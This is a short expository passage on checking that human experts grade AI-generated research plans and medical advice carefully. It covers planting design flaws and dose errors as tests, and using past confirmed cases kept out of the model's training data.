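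Claim checking works well for research reports if experts have access to the sources and enough time to read them. Research plans contain fewer facts to verify, so planting design flaws in them, such as a missing control group, is a better test of whether experts read critically. Developers can then carry out a small random sample of the plans. Computational experiments are the easiest to start with because they need no laboratory or patients.

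For medical advice, planted errors in doses and thresholds test the details that rubrics most often leave out. Experts can check many claims against a guideline in minutes, but they also need a separate list of essential warnings, because checking claims does not reveal omissions. Following new patients is slow, and it would be unethical to give some of them advice that researchers expect to be worse. Researchers can avoid the wait by using past cases with a confirmed diagnosis, as long as those cases were not in the model's training data. Such cases can show whether the model's diagnosis was right, but not whether a patient would have understood or followed the advice.
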